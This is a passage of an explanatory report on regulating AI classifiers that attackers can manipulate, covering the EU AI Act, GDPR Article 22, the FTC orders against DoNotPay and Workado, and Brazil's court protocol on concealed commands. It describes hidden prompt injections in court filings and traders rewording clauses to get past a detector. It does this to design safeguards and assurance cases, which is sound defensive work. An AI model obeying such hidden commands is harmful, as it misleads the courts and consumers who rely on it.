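The guidelines are not law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the firm expects national authorities to follow the Commission. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation on the guidelines closed on 23 July 2026 and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

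### Dates and standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. It gives late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons.

Systems already on the market have longer to comply. A supplier that starts selling a résumé screener to private employers in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Rebuilding the screener to resist a new attack might count as such a change, which gives the supplier a reason to leave a known weakness unfixed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

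Standards matter because "appropriate" is too vague to test against. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard can be presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, including skipping the final vote on a draft that does well in its public enquiry.

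The first standards cover management more than attacks. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, gives 12 July 2026 as the adoption date of EN 18286, on quality management, and 14 October as the date of entry into force. Such a standard governs how a supplier organises its work, but a supplier that does this well can still sell a classifier that eight inserted words defeat. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, is more relevant here because it is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a measure deals adequately with a vulnerability. It went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. Until the Commission endorses such a standard, a supplier has to use its own tests to argue that its protection is appropriate.

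### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the exception is for a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, state their view and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would make the contract exception easier to use.

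For a service with a confidence gate, "solely" mostly covers the confident answers, which staff do not review. An attack that raises a model's confidence in a wrong answer therefore also moves the case into the group that legally requires safeguards. An organisation cannot avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to someone else. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

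Article 22 protects only natural persons. A job applicant or benefit claimant can rely on it, and a self-employed shopkeeper might be able to. A company cannot, so if the detector flags one of its lawful clauses, the company must use the ordinary procedures for challenging an authority.

### Two American orders on unsupported claims

In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, announced a complaint against DoNotPay, a subscription service that advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. The company had also claimed that it could find legal violations on a small business's website from only an email address, which the FTC alleged was false or misleading.

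The commissioners approved the final order 5-0 on 16 January 2025. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence to support the claim.

The second case is more relevant here because it involved a text classifier. Workado sold a program that judged whether a person or an AI system had written a text. It advertised 98 per cent accuracy, a claim that covered "all types of text" from generative AI, according to the Federal Register (2025) notice. According to the FTC, its complaint cited independent testing that found 53 per cent accuracy on general-purpose content. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent if half the texts in that test came from AI. The complaint alleged that the company had trained or tuned the underlying model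 only for academic writing.

Under the final order, Workado may make claims about how well such a product works only if they are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them at the time. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers and file compliance reports for four years. The FTC approved the order by three votes to none, on 28 August 2025 according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

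Workado's classifier, which nobody had attacked, allegedly failed on ordinary texts of a kind it wasn't trained on. A supplier of contract detectors could run into the same problem by testing on phone contracts and advertising the result for insurance policies.

The two orders set a weaker standard than their language suggests. They settle allegations, bind only the companies involved, and apply to what a company claims. Under these orders, a supplier would need evidence from attacks if it claimed that traders can't fool its detector, but not if it never mentioned attacks. Even for ordinary performance, it is unclear what evidence suffices. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) expects regulators to want information about both testing and training, but calls the standards unsettled.

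States have begun to regulate the decisions themselves. From 1 January 2027, rules that California's privacy agency completed in September 2025 will require businesses covered by the state's privacy law to give notice before they let software replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as those on jobs and loans. People will also have a right to information about how the software reached its result and, with exceptions, to opt out. The rules cover decisions about individuals, so they would do little to regulate a detector that reads a company's contract.

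### Brazil's protocol on concealed commands

In Brazil, Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the judiciary, governs how courts develop and use AI. It sorts uses by risk, requires human supervision and leaves the judge responsible for the decision.

On 27 May 2026, two weeks after the Parauapebas judgment, the council's AI committee approved a protocol on concealed commands. The news agency Folhapress reported that it includes:

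- a human check of documents before the AI system reads them;
- a "black box" that preserves the fraudulent data for investigators;
- limits that stop the software from writing phrases such as "I grant the request";
- audits, security tests, guidelines for buying AI tools, and training for judges and staff.

Keeping the evidence is probably the most useful measure, because it lets an office check later whether a hidden command worked. Human review offers limited protection, since staff can't see white text without software and Brazil's courts have 75 million cases. Blocking phrases that sound like rulings keeps a draft from being mistaken for a judgment, but it wouldn't correct a summary that leaves out the bank's best argument.

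The committee approved the protocol, but the full council still had to vote on it, on a date that its president, Edson Fachin, would choose. Courts should treat the protocol as a recommendation unless they can show that the council later voted to adopt it. The resolution, by contrast, is already in force.

### An assurance case for the detector

When no specific rule covers a system, an authority can use an assurance case to explain why it trusts the system. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is fit for a stated use. Engineers write them for railways and nuclear plants. The example below is for a consumer authority's unfair-clause detector, and its thresholds are illustrative.

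The top claim is that the authority can leave a contract unread if the detector flags nothing in it. Five subclaims have to hold.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Stop this use if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 70% of unfair clauses in ordinary contracts | Expert labels on complete contracts by drafters absent from the training data | Experts disagree; new kinds of contract | A quarterly sample puts the rate below 70% |
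| A trader's lawyer with five days can hide at most 20% of the clauses it catches | Attacks by a lawyer and by software, with experts checking the results | A more skilled or more patient attacker | One wording turns up that works in many contracts |
| The detector reads what the customer sees | Comparison of files with pages | Ways of hiding text that nobody tried | A live contract contains a difference that the comparison missed |
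| Staff find important clauses that it misses | Random reading of unflagged clauses; complaints | A clause in a single large contract | Staff fall behind with the reading |
| The authority can correct a wrong label in time | Records of past corrections | Errors that nobody reports | Corrections regularly miss the deadline |

Suppose the tests produce the invented results used earlier, in which the detector caught 100 of 125 unfair clauses and attacks hid 45 of those 100. The first subclaim holds, because the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate runs from about 72 to 86 per cent, but the second fails badly. Since the top claim needs all five subclaims, the authority must still read unflagged contracts.

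The detector can still be useful if it is claimed only to help lawyers decide what to read first. If 1,000 of 10,000 clauses are unfair and lawyers have time to read 300, they will find about 30 unfair clauses by choosing at random. A detector that catches 800 unfair clauses and wrongly flags 200 fair ones gives them a list in which four in five clauses are unfair, so they will find about 240 by reading 300 from the list. If every trader attacks and 45 per cent of the caught clauses disappear from the list, 440 unfair and 200 fair ones remain, and the lawyers will find about 206. That is still far more than they would find by chance, though they will mostly be clauses whose authors were bad at hiding them.

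The same results justify using the detector to decide which clauses staff read first and rule out using it to clear contracts. In practice, busy staff can end up reading only the flagged clauses, which amounts to clearing the rest. The authority should therefore accept the narrower claim, that the detector helps set the reading order, only if some reading time always goes to unflagged clauses.

How much that reading achieves depends on how widely a clause has spread. If lawyers read 3 per cent of unflagged clauses each quarter, the chance that they come across one particular clause within two years is

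$$1-0.97^{8}\approx 0.22$$

If 50 shops have copied the clause, the chance of finding at least one copy in a single quarter is $1-0.97^{50}$, or about 78 per cent. Random reading is therefore likely to find wording that many small shops share, but likely to miss a clause that only one platform uses, even if that platform has a million customers. For the fourth subclaim to hold, the lawyers should read in full the contracts with the most customers, whether or not the detector flags them.

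The third subclaim will never be certain. Smith reports that the AI suppliers he spoke to treat uploaded documents as untrusted, but accept that no system can certify a document as completely free of injected commands. The assurance case should record this doubt and who has accepted it. It should also have a date and a version number.

### How much to publish

People can contest a label only if they know that it exists and what it is based on, but traders can use the same information to find wording that passes. Keeping the detector secret stops traders from testing drafts on it, but does little against flawed arguments found by attacking a public model. It also prevents outside researchers from examining the detector and finding its faults.

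The conflict is smaller if the authority separates the reasons for a decision from the workings of the program. Suppose it tells a trader that a clause charges six percentage points above the base rate and that the law allows five. An honest trader can then correct the clause, and a dishonest one learns only what the law already requires. If the authority adds that the clause scored 0.82 against a threshold of 0.5 and that the word "interest" contributed most, the extra detail helps only the dishonest trader, who learns what to rewrite and how far the score has to fall.

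In February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data-protection law entitles a person to an intelligible explanation of how their data led to an automated decision, and that a complex formula is not such an explanation. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

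An authority could publish the detector's purpose, the version in use, its error rates by type of clause, the overall attack success rate and a summary of the assurance case. It would withhold the score for each clause, the threshold and the wordings that evaded the detector. Independent examiners should get everything, under a duty of confidence, because otherwise nobody outside the authority could check the published figures.

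### When a label is wrong

When a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the AI Act helps to decide a person's case, Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to tell that person. Under Article 86, a person whom the decision significantly harms can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The 2025 amendments to the EU directive on out-of-court disputes between consumers and traders require notice when automated means are in use and let the parties request human review of the outcome. According to the draft guidelines, these safeguards also apply to software that falls outside the AI Act.

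These rights can correct an error only if the notice arrives while the person can still act. The notice should give the label, its consequence, the deadline for objecting and the version of the text that the program processed, since an applicant may find that the extraction dropped a page. In court, both parties should receive any summary that the judge receives, because a litigant can't object to an omission in a summary they haven't seen.

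The reasons for a decision should connect the facts to the rule. An honest claimant can't answer "your claim resembles fraudulent claims" but can respond with a correction to "the receipt is dated two days after the reported theft." If a program can give only the vague kind of reason, a person has to find a specific one before the office refuses the claim. Likewise, a lawyer accused of tampering should be able to see the alleged hidden text and explain it before any fine, since human reviewers confirmed only about a third of the flags when Brazil's Superior Court scanned its filings.

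An appeal needs a reviewer who did not make the first decision, reads the original document and has the power to change the result. The office should also give the reviewer enough time. The student at Adelphi University did not get a reviewer who was separate from the first decision, and the head of the humanities agency lacked the power to change the result. An urgent complaint wrongly sorted as routine can't wait for a full appeal, so the person who wrote it needs a way to reach someone the same day, even though some people will abuse that option.

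All of this helps only people who know a decision went against them, and customers rarely learn that a detector has missed an unfair clause. A private tool should therefore never present a lack of warning as a finding that a clause is lawful, and both these tools and authorities should let any consumer ask for a person to review a clause. Once an authority confirms that it missed an unfair clause, it should require every trader using the clause to tell the customers who have already paid under it.
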